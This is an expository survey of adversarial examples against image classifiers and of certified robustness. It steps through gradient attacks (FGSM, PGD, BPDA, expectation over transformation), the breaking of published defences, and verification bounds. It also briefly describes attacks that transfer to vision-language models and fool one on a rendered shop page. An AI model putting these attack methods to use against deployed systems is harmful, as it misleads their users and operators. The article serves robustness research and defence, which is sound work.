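# Adversarial examples in image classifiers and certified robustness: what attacks show, what proofs guarantee, and the case of verified tree ensembles

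## What an adversarial example is, and what it means to certify against one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gets it wrong. With images, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. For example, a classifier might output "speed limit" for a picture that still plainly shows a stop sign. Researchers demonstrated the effect on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an efficient way to produce such inputs using the classifier's gradients, and one of them coined the term while breaking deep image networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recounts this history. It also describes how researchers then published defences and tested them against fairly weak attacks, and how stronger attacks later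 broke those defences.

That record is the main reason for certification. A certificate is a mathematical proof, for one image, that no change within stated limits alters the classifier's decision. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that does alter the decision, and a certificate gives a lower bound.

### Classifiers, threat models and distances

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that each lies between 0 and 1, which makes an image with n pixel values a point x in the cube [0,1]ⁿ. An image classifier is a function f that maps each point in the cube to a list of scores, one per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines neural network classifiers this way, but the definition applies to any model that computes such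 scores.

A threat model states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The usual limit on changes is a norm ball, the set of all images within distance ε of the original. Two distances matter most here. The l∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single pixel, and the l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a 28×28 image by 0.1, the l∞ size is 0.1 and the l2 size is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If the attacker instead turns one pixel from black (0) to white (1), both sizes are 1.

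Papers give ε for l∞ either as a decimal or as grey levels out of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 levels, and a budget of 0.3 allows about 76. A useful budget is below 0.5, because at ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label them all correctly.

A white-box attacker has the whole model, a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. What the attacker knows matters a great deal for attacks, but it doesn't affect a certificate over a norm ball, because the proof covers every point in the ball however the attacker found it.

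The minimal adversarial perturbation of an image x with correct label y is

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that f predicts a class other than y on x + δ, with x + δ still in [0,1]ⁿ.

The quantity r* is also called the "minimum adversarial distortion" or "robustness radius". If the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong, r* is 0. An image is robust at ε when r* is larger than ε, and true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images that are robust at ε.

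### Two bounds on one number

An attack searches for a δ that changes the classifier's prediction. If it finds one of size 0.08, then r* is at most 0.08. A certificate at radius 0.03 shows that r* is at least 0.03. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks as computing upper bounds on r*, and verifiers as computing lower bounds or sometimes the exact value.

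The same ordering carries over to a whole test set. Every image with a certificate at ε really is robust, and every robust image survives any attack whatever. Therefore

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy,

where certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and a verifier proves stable at ε, and empirical robust accuracy is the share that it gets right and the attacks tried so far have not broken.

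Usually nobody knows the middle term. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed it exactly for a few small networks that classify handwritten digits. For one of them, at an l∞ budget of 0.3, the published error rates convert to these accuracies:

| Measure at ε = 0.3 | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Correct on the unaltered image | 88.60% |
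| Correct and not broken by a strong gradient attack | 77.30% |
| True robust accuracy | 74.21% |
| Certified by the best earlier method | 64.97% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so the attack missed 309 that it could have broken, and the earlier certificate failed to certify 924 that were robust. The certificate's failures are more surprising, because training had optimised this network for that kind of certificate. The attack missed more images at larger budgets. On four networks of the same design, trained and tested at budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, it missed 27, 114, 309 and 976 images.

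Without an exact answer, all one has is the interval. Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give a digit classifier for which one verifier certified 22% of inputs and a combination of two certified 36%, while the upper bound stood at 48%. For the remaining 12% of inputs there is neither a proof nor a counterexample. (Readers who look up the paper should know that it calls the verified share "empirical robust accuracy", a name that elsewhere usually goes to the figure from attacks.)

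### What each answer permits one to conclude

"Attack found" is the easiest answer to trust because anyone can check it without knowing how the attack works, by running the classifier on the altered image and measuring the image's distance from the original. A confirmed error proves that the classifier is not robust on the original image at that ε, but not that the attack found the smallest change that causes an error.

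A failed attack gives no bound on r*. It is evidence of robustness only to the extent that the attack would have succeeded on a non-robust image, which depends on both the attack and the defence. Tjeng and colleagues found that their gradient attack was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when r* was close to ε, so even a good attack is least reliable on borderline images.

A "proved" result rules out every attack within the ball, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it applies only to one image, one norm and one ε. An l∞ certificate of radius ε is also an l2 certificate of radius ε, because the l∞ ball contains the l2 ball of the same radius. An l2 certificate of radius ε guarantees a much smaller l∞ radius, only ε/28 on a 784-pixel image. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, found that networks with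 provable robustness in one norm had no useful guarantee in the others, and they had to train for several norms at once to get one.

"Unknown" means either that the image is not robust or that the verifier's analysis was too loose to prove that it is, so it isn't necessarily evidence against the classifier. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (2021) reports experiments in which simple interval arithmetic certified no images for a digit classifier at any ε tested, while other methods certified part of the test set for the same model. A certified accuracy of zero can therefore result entirely from a loose verification method.

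A verifier is sound if it never declares an input robust when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers "robust" or "not robust", and incomplete if it may answer "unknown". A certificate is a proof only if the verifier is sound, and incomplete verifiers normally are. The classifier's decision cannot change within the ball if the correct class's score stays above every rival's, which means that the smallest margin between them anywhere in the ball is positive for each rival. A complete verifier determines whether these minimum margins are positive, while an incomplete one computes lower bounds on them, which are easier to find. If the bounds are positive for every rival, the input is robust. If any bound is negative, the true minimum could still be positive, so the verifier cannot tell from the bound whether the input is robust.

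In practice, complete verifiers can also leave images undecided, because people set time limits. Tjeng and colleagues stopped their complete verifier after 1,200 seconds per image, so for one network they could only place the true error rate between 14.36% and 30.81%. On the same network, an older, incomplete verifier had certified 372 images on which the complete one ran out of time.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) lists three main routes to a lower bound on r* for neural networks: formal verification, networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, and randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image. Because smoothing relies on random samples, its certificate is sound only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

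### A classifier for which the bounds meet

For a linear classifier with two classes, the attack and the proof are nearly the same calculation. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with one weight per pixel, and let the sign of s decide the class. Suppose s(x) = 2 and the attacker may move each pixel by up to ε. Moving pixel i changes the score by its weight times the move, so the most that this pixel can take away is ε|wᵢ|. All pixels together can take away at most ε Σ|wᵢ|. As long as that total stays below 2, the score stays positive and the decision cannot change, which is a certificate. The attacker can also achieve the whole reduction, by lowering every pixel with a positive weight and raising every pixel with a negative one. The score then reaches zero exactly when ε Σ|wᵢ| = 2. Upper and lower bound coincide:

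r* = |s(x)| / Σ|wᵢ|.

With 784 pixels and a mean absolute weight of 0.05, the absolute weights sum to 39.2 and r* = 2/39.2 ≈ 0.051. That is 13.01 grey levels out of 255, so an attacker restricted to whole grey levels would need 14. At a budget of r*, each pixel changes the score by only about 0.0026 on average, but the attack works because all 784 pixels shift the score in the same direction. With 3,072 pixel values and the same score and mean weight, r* would drop to 0.013, a little over 3 grey levels.

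Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the general version for any number of classes. For each rival class, they divide the gap in scores by the size of the difference between the two weight vectors, then take the smallest result. They measure that size by the sum of absolute values for an l∞ attacker and by Euclidean length for an l2 attacker.

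The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. A black pixel cannot go darker, and digit images are mostly black background. If half of the total weight were on pixels with no room to move in the harmful direction, and the others had enough room, r* would double to about 0.102. The formula would still give a valid certificate at 0.051, but no attack would succeed at that radius. Even here, the bounds meet only when the certificate and the attack use the same set of allowed images.

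### Why deep networks have no such formula

Many image networks consist of linear layers separated by units called ReLUs, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear. The input space therefore splits into many flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula. Croce and Hein compare the distance from x to the decision boundary predicted by the formula for its region with the distance from x to the nearest edge of that region. If the predicted boundary is no farther than the edge, its distance is exactly r*. If the edge is closer, r* is only known to be at least the distance to the edge, since a different formula applies beyond it.

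The large number of regions makes verification hard. One of the digit networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified has 4,804 ReLUs, and within a ball of radius 0.1 an average of 121 of them could be either on or off. That allows up to 2¹²¹ combinations. Their solver ruled out nearly all of them without checking each one, and took about 3.5 seconds per image. On a network with the same design but trained on adversarial examples, 546 ReLUs were undecided and the average time rose to 136 seconds.

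Minimising over all these regions is a non-convex problem, so a search that only moves downhill can stop at a point lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. A failed attack therefore does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Li and colleagues cite a stronger result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

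### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of threshold tests. Each internal node checks whether one feature is at most some threshold, such as whether pixel 312 is at most 0.4, and sends the input left or right accordingly. The input ends at a leaf, which holds a class label or a number. All inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes, so for a single tree r* is the distance from the input to the nearest box with a different label.

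A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Gradient boosted decision trees (GBDT) are trained one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees, and the classifier adds up their leaf values. Chen and colleagues treat both as a sum of leaf values. For two classes, the sign of the sum determines the prediction; with more classes, the classifier picks the one with the highest total. The sum is constant within each overlap of boxes and jumps at the edges, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Exact verification of an ensemble is NP-complete in general, as it is for networks, but the structure is simple enough that the exact r* can sometimes be computed.

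### The image collections

Four standard datasets supply nearly all the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | items of clothing | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | varies, usually cropped to 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 |

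Results on one dataset do not translate directly to another, partly because the customary budgets differ. Tjeng and colleagues used l∞ budgets of 0.1 to 0.4 on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white and tolerate large changes in pixel values, but only 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network for the larger budget misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images, so its certified accuracy could not exceed 27%. Size also limits the choice of method. In the survey by Li and colleagues, complete verifiers scaled no further than CIFAR-10, deterministic incomplete ones scaled to a reduced version of ImageNet, and only randomized smoothing scaled to full ImageNet.

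## Attacks on image networks, and defences that failed under stronger ones

The upper bound that an attack gives is only as tight as the attack's search. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran the first such search on deep image networks. They took an image x and a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r, in l2 norm, that made the network assign x + r to l while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a substitute:

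c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is low when the network gives class l a high probability, and the constant c sets how strongly a large change is penalised. The attack searches over values of c and minimises the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser.

The search succeeded on every image and every network they tried. They got AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, to label every one of a set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich", using changes too faint to see. Random noise did far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to 0%.

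The altered images also fooled networks that the search had not used. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units and tested them on one with two hidden layers of 100. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, although it made no errors on images distorted more heavily by random noise. Between other pairs of digit classifiers, the rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Some examples transferred even when the two networks shared no training images, so the flaw could not be an accident of one training run.

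### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found that they could skip most of the search. Let J(x, y) be the loss that training minimises, which is low when the network gives the correct class y a high probability. Its gradient with respect to the image, written ∇ₓJ, holds one number per pixel value: the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients during training, yields all these numbers in one pass. The fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

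x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

A pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient, because an l∞ budget limits each pixel separately, and changing one pixel less does not allow another to change more.

For a linear classifier, this is the optimal attack derived earlier, whose effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the attack to work on them too, because designers choose units such as ReLUs that behave linearly over wide ranges and so are easy to train.

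In tests on MNIST at ε = 0.25, the method caused a softmax classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. This classifier is linear apart from a final step that turns scores into probabilities. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. People could still read the altered digits easily.

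### Two explanations

If near-linearity is the cause, shallow linear models should be vulnerable too, and the softmax classifier did even worse than the maxout network. A single step should often be enough to fool a model, as it was here. Strongly non-linear models should resist better, as Goodfellow and colleagues reported for radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. They also claimed that linearity explains why adversarial examples transfer between models.

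What this leaves open is why training settles on weights that a faint pattern can exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

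It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones. On this account, adversarial examples arise because networks use faint but real patterns that people cannot see.

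Ilyas and colleagues tested whether, as this account predicts, a network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from adversarial changes. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, say a dog, picked another class, say cat, and added a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classified the image as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", so nearly all the training images looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. When they had picked the new classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In another version, they gave each class one fixed target, so that every dog was labelled "cat". A network that had learned the visible content would then call real dogs cats and score near zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. If adversarial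 changes were only quirks of one network, neither training set could have taught another network to classify real photographs.

They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained (robust) network. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with good robust accuracy, while the same procedure with a non-robust source network produced almost no robustness. Transfer also fits the account. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the mislabelled images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the source network.

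These experiments show that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, but do not rule out others. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit such features and from which a new network learns nothing useful. The linear account could also be right about the same networks, since it concerns the shape of the classifier, while the feature account concerns which features in the data help the classifier predict labels. The linear account implies making models less linear, whereas the feature account implies penalising the use of non-robust features during training, even if that reduces accuracy. Penalising non-robust features has worked better so far, as the defences below show.

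### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

One long step follows the gradient at the original image, and the gradient may point elsewhere a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an l∞ budget it works as follows:

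1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the result does not fool the classifier, start again from another random point.

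Steps 2 to 4 amount to x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x_t, y))), where Π is the correction in step 4. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 steps. A pixel's value could thus move a total distance of up to 0.4, enough to go from the centre of the ball to its edge and partly back.

They used the same attack for training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with single-step examples, mixed half and half with clean ones, and cut the maxout network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size helped very little, with error still at 86.2% or above. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one formula, in which θ stands for the network's weights:

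min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training on what the attack finds. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the weights as if the altered images were the data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

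Training against a weak attack in the inner problem can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on single-step examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that this attack produces, and PGD still broke them completely. The 17.9% error rate from 2014 was measured against a one-step attack, so it is not an upper bound on the error rate under a longer search.

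PGD training gave much better figures, and the MNIST network shows how they depend on the effort behind the attack:

| Attack at ε = 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One gradient step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The last row is the headline result, but it only marks where the experiments stopped. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 grey levels, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The same design reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points. Robust training also needed larger networks, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

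Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found many separate local maxima with nearly the same loss. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find one with much higher loss, so a network robust against PGD would be robust against all such attacks. They called this a guarantee, but their evidence was experimental, and they acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. They published their networks and invited others to attack them.

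### Attacks that need only the output

An attacker without access to a network's weights cannot compute its gradient, but can attack a substitute network and rely on the resulting examples transferring to the target. How well this works depends on the substitute. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 7 steps of PGD with full access reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Examples made on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, while those made on an ordinarily trained version of the same network left it at 86.0%. Undefended targets are much easier to attack this way. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that plain PGD against public image encoders transfers even to commercial vision-language models.

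Other attacks query the target itself. If it returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the score for the correct class changes. Doing this for every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image takes over 3,000 queries per gradient. Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It alters randomly placed square patches and keeps each alteration that brings the classifier closer to an error. Decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. A typical one starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it towards the original for as long as the error persists.

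All these attackers know less than one who has the weights, so they should do worse. When they do better, the attacker with the weights is following a misleading gradient.

### Seven defences that hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced a whole group of apparently strong defences to this one effect. They examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access, leaving out two that came with proofs. That left nine. Seven of them relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients: the design denied gradient-based attacks a usable gradient, but the adversarial examples were still there. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. (The paper's conclusion speaks of circumventing seven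 of nine, which counts the partial success as a full one.)

| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | crop, compress or reassemble the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags inputs with unusual distances to their neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
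| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | rescales and shifts the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards ones that are likely under a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a close match from an image generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | trains on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
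| Cascade adversarial training | also trains on examples made for an earlier network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Six of the nine figures are for an l∞ budget of 0.031, or 8 grey levels. Cascade training was tested at half that budget, and the input transformations and Defense-GAN were tested with l2 budgets. Some papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but the figures in the first seven rows are for the defence without it. The local intrinsic dimensionality paper proposed its method for detecting adversarial examples and did not present it as a defence.

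The inventors of thermometer encoding designed it to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves that string as it is and occasionally flips one digit. The output therefore changes in jumps, and its gradient with respect to the pixel is zero or undefined. The inventors knew that ordinary PGD could not work on such a network, so they wrote their own attack for the encoded input, which left accuracy at 50%.

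Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding when computing the network's output, but replaced each jump with a ramp when computing the gradient. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example. Accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. For JPEG compression, the attacker computes the gradient as if compression did nothing, because the compressed image looks much like the original.

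Randomised defences required a different change to the attack, because the network behaves differently on each run and the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. Ten runs per step were enough to defeat the pruning defence. The inventors of random resizing had attacked it with a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack over more patterns as "computationally impossible". Averaging over random patterns reduced accuracy to 0%.

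PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean the input with a long internal computation, through which gradients tend to vanish or explode. A change of variable can avoid this problem. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one that its generator can produce, so the attackers searched the generator's outputs and found adversarial examples there. A perfect version of the defence would pass these through unchanged and have 0% accuracy. The actual version makes small errors in matching the image, and those errors spoiled the attack. A BPDA attack then succeeded on 45% of images, which is why this case counts as partial. The remaining 55% accuracy is thus partly due to the defence's matching errors.

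Adversarial training and cascade training were the two defences whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce below the published claims. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. That is lower than adversarial training achieves alone, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for BPDA.

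Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that give hidden gradients away, each of which contradicts something that must hold for a properly working attack:

- a single step succeeds more often than many steps
- an attack without gradients beats one with them
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate
- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero

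The thermometer paper's own results showed one of these symptoms. Examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger attack with full access left it at 80%. The checks can miss cases, as Athalye and colleagues note, but they take very little effort.

Combining weak defences does not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports successful attacks on combinations of input filters and on an ensemble of detectors, and finds that the combined defences were not significantly harder to fool than their parts.

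### Thirteen more, with adaptive evaluations

Researchers concluded that each defence should be tested with an adaptive attack. Few papers did so in 2017, about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, covering a variety of ideas, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below its published figure. Most of the defences added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind them acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

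Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for this. Many papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. In seven of the thirteen cases, part of the remedy was to attack the whole system, including steps such as preprocessing. In five, the original attack had maximised the wrong quantity. Suppose an attacker must both fool a classifier and evade a detector, and maximises the sum of two scores, one for each goal. The sum can become very large because the classifier is badly wrong, even though the detector still flags the input. Even a perfect optimiser would then fail, so more steps or restarts would not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss function inconsistent.

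Two years after the ICLR study, one of the thirteen defences was designed to hide its gradients. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the image alters which units are active and makes the output change abruptly. In several cases, a gradient-free attack worked better than a gradient-based one.

Tramèr and colleagues used attacks that were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

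### A standard set of attacks

That conclusion is awkward for anyone comparing fifty defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) settled for a fixed test that anyone can run without tuning, and offered it as a minimum. They began with two weaknesses of PGD.

If the step size in projected gradient descent (PGD) is too large, the search jumps over good points, and if it is too small, the search gets stuck near the start. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them whenever fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

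The other weakness is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Multiply all of a network's scores by 1,000 and every prediction stays the same, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in roughly this condition. PGD was useless against it until they divided the scores by a constant. Their replacement loss is

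−(z_y − largest other score) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Scaling all the scores changes numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio stays put. Over 43 models, the loss mattered more than the step rule. Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the new loss, while the best ordinary PGD variant left 54.84% and 50.47%.

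AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image: Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, a gradient attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two attacks that each break 30% of the images can together break up to 60%, so using different attacks is more effective than running one for longer. Square Attack is included largely to test defences that hide their gradients.

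Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. The attack gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reported that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and, separately, the lowest accuracy under any known attack, because an attack tailored to a model sometimes finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses.

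Because the test is fixed, designers can also pass it by tailoring a defence to those four attacks. The leaderboard therefore works best for defences that resemble adversarial training, where the gradient is informative. A defence built on a new principle still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, even if its AutoAttack score is high.

### JPEG compression again, in 2026

The gap between ordinary and adaptive tests remains. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of cleaning images before they reach a vision-language model. The model had to choose a requested product from five on a rendered shop page, and the attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64 grey levels per pixel value. That change is visible, at eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the task is not plain classification, but the test has a familiar structure.

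JPEG compression at quality 60 kept accuracy at 40.0% (24 of 60 pages) against attackers who knew the model but not the defence, some of whom had already optimised their changes to survive random compression. When the attack continued for 60 more steps through the actual defence, using BPDA to get past the compression step, accuracy fell to 8.3% (5 pages). The sample is small, but the 95% intervals, 28.3–51.7% and 1.7–16.7%, do not overlap. BPDA was eight years old by then, and Athalye and colleagues had already used it against JPEG compression.

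Lin and colleagues also tested diffusion purifiers, which add noise to the image and remove it again with a generative model. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 57.5% with one purifier, but only from 89.2% to 80.8% with a stronger setting. Some of the second result may reflect real robustness, but a better attack might lower accuracy further, because the gradient has to pass through the denoising model and through fresh noise at every step of the attack. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the accuracies under attack as upper bounds.

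### When a failed attack is good evidence

Thermometer encoding's inventors tested it with an attack that failed on half of the test images, although every one of those images had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The attack's failure on any one of them was therefore very weak evidence of robustness. The same kind of failure against adversarial training is much stronger evidence.

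Mądry and colleagues checked for the symptoms of hidden gradients and found none. Their accuracy figures also changed little once the attack's search was long enough. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 4.2 points when the search went from 7 to 20 steps, and they saw no significant further drop with other settings. Athalye and colleagues, who broke seven other defences in the same study, reduced accuracy under adversarial training to 47%, no lower than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. In 2020, Croce and Hein still listed adversarial training as one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. Repeated failure by capable attackers with full access and a reason to succeed is about the best evidence of robustness that attacks can provide. A single test by a defence's own inventors is much weaker evidence, given what happened to the thirteen defences.

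The 2020 survey of models gives a rough idea of the usual error. About one in four published figures was too high by more than 10%, and most of the rest were too high by a smaller amount. We can measure the error directly where exact values are known, as for the small digit networks above and some tree ensembles.

All this concerns averages over a test set. An attack that misses existing adversarial examples for 3 images in 100 still gives a good enough estimate of robust accuracy for many purposes, such as comparing two training methods. But when the attack fails on a particular image, we can't tell whether the image is robust or the attack missed an adversarial example.

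## Certifying a neural network by bounding its outputs

When an attack fails to find an adversarial example, a verifier can still prove that none exists in the ball by showing that the correct class's margin over every other class stays positive throughout it. Verifiers differ in how tightly they bound the smallest margin and in how long they take.

### Why an exact answer can take exponential time

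Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Exact verification means deciding whether any input in a given region produces a given kind of output, such as a higher score for a wrong class than for the correct one.

A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues translated a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true.

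The network has one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes the negation of x as 1 − x. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The last layer adds up these values. With n clauses, the sum reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so a verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches n has solved the 3-SAT problem.

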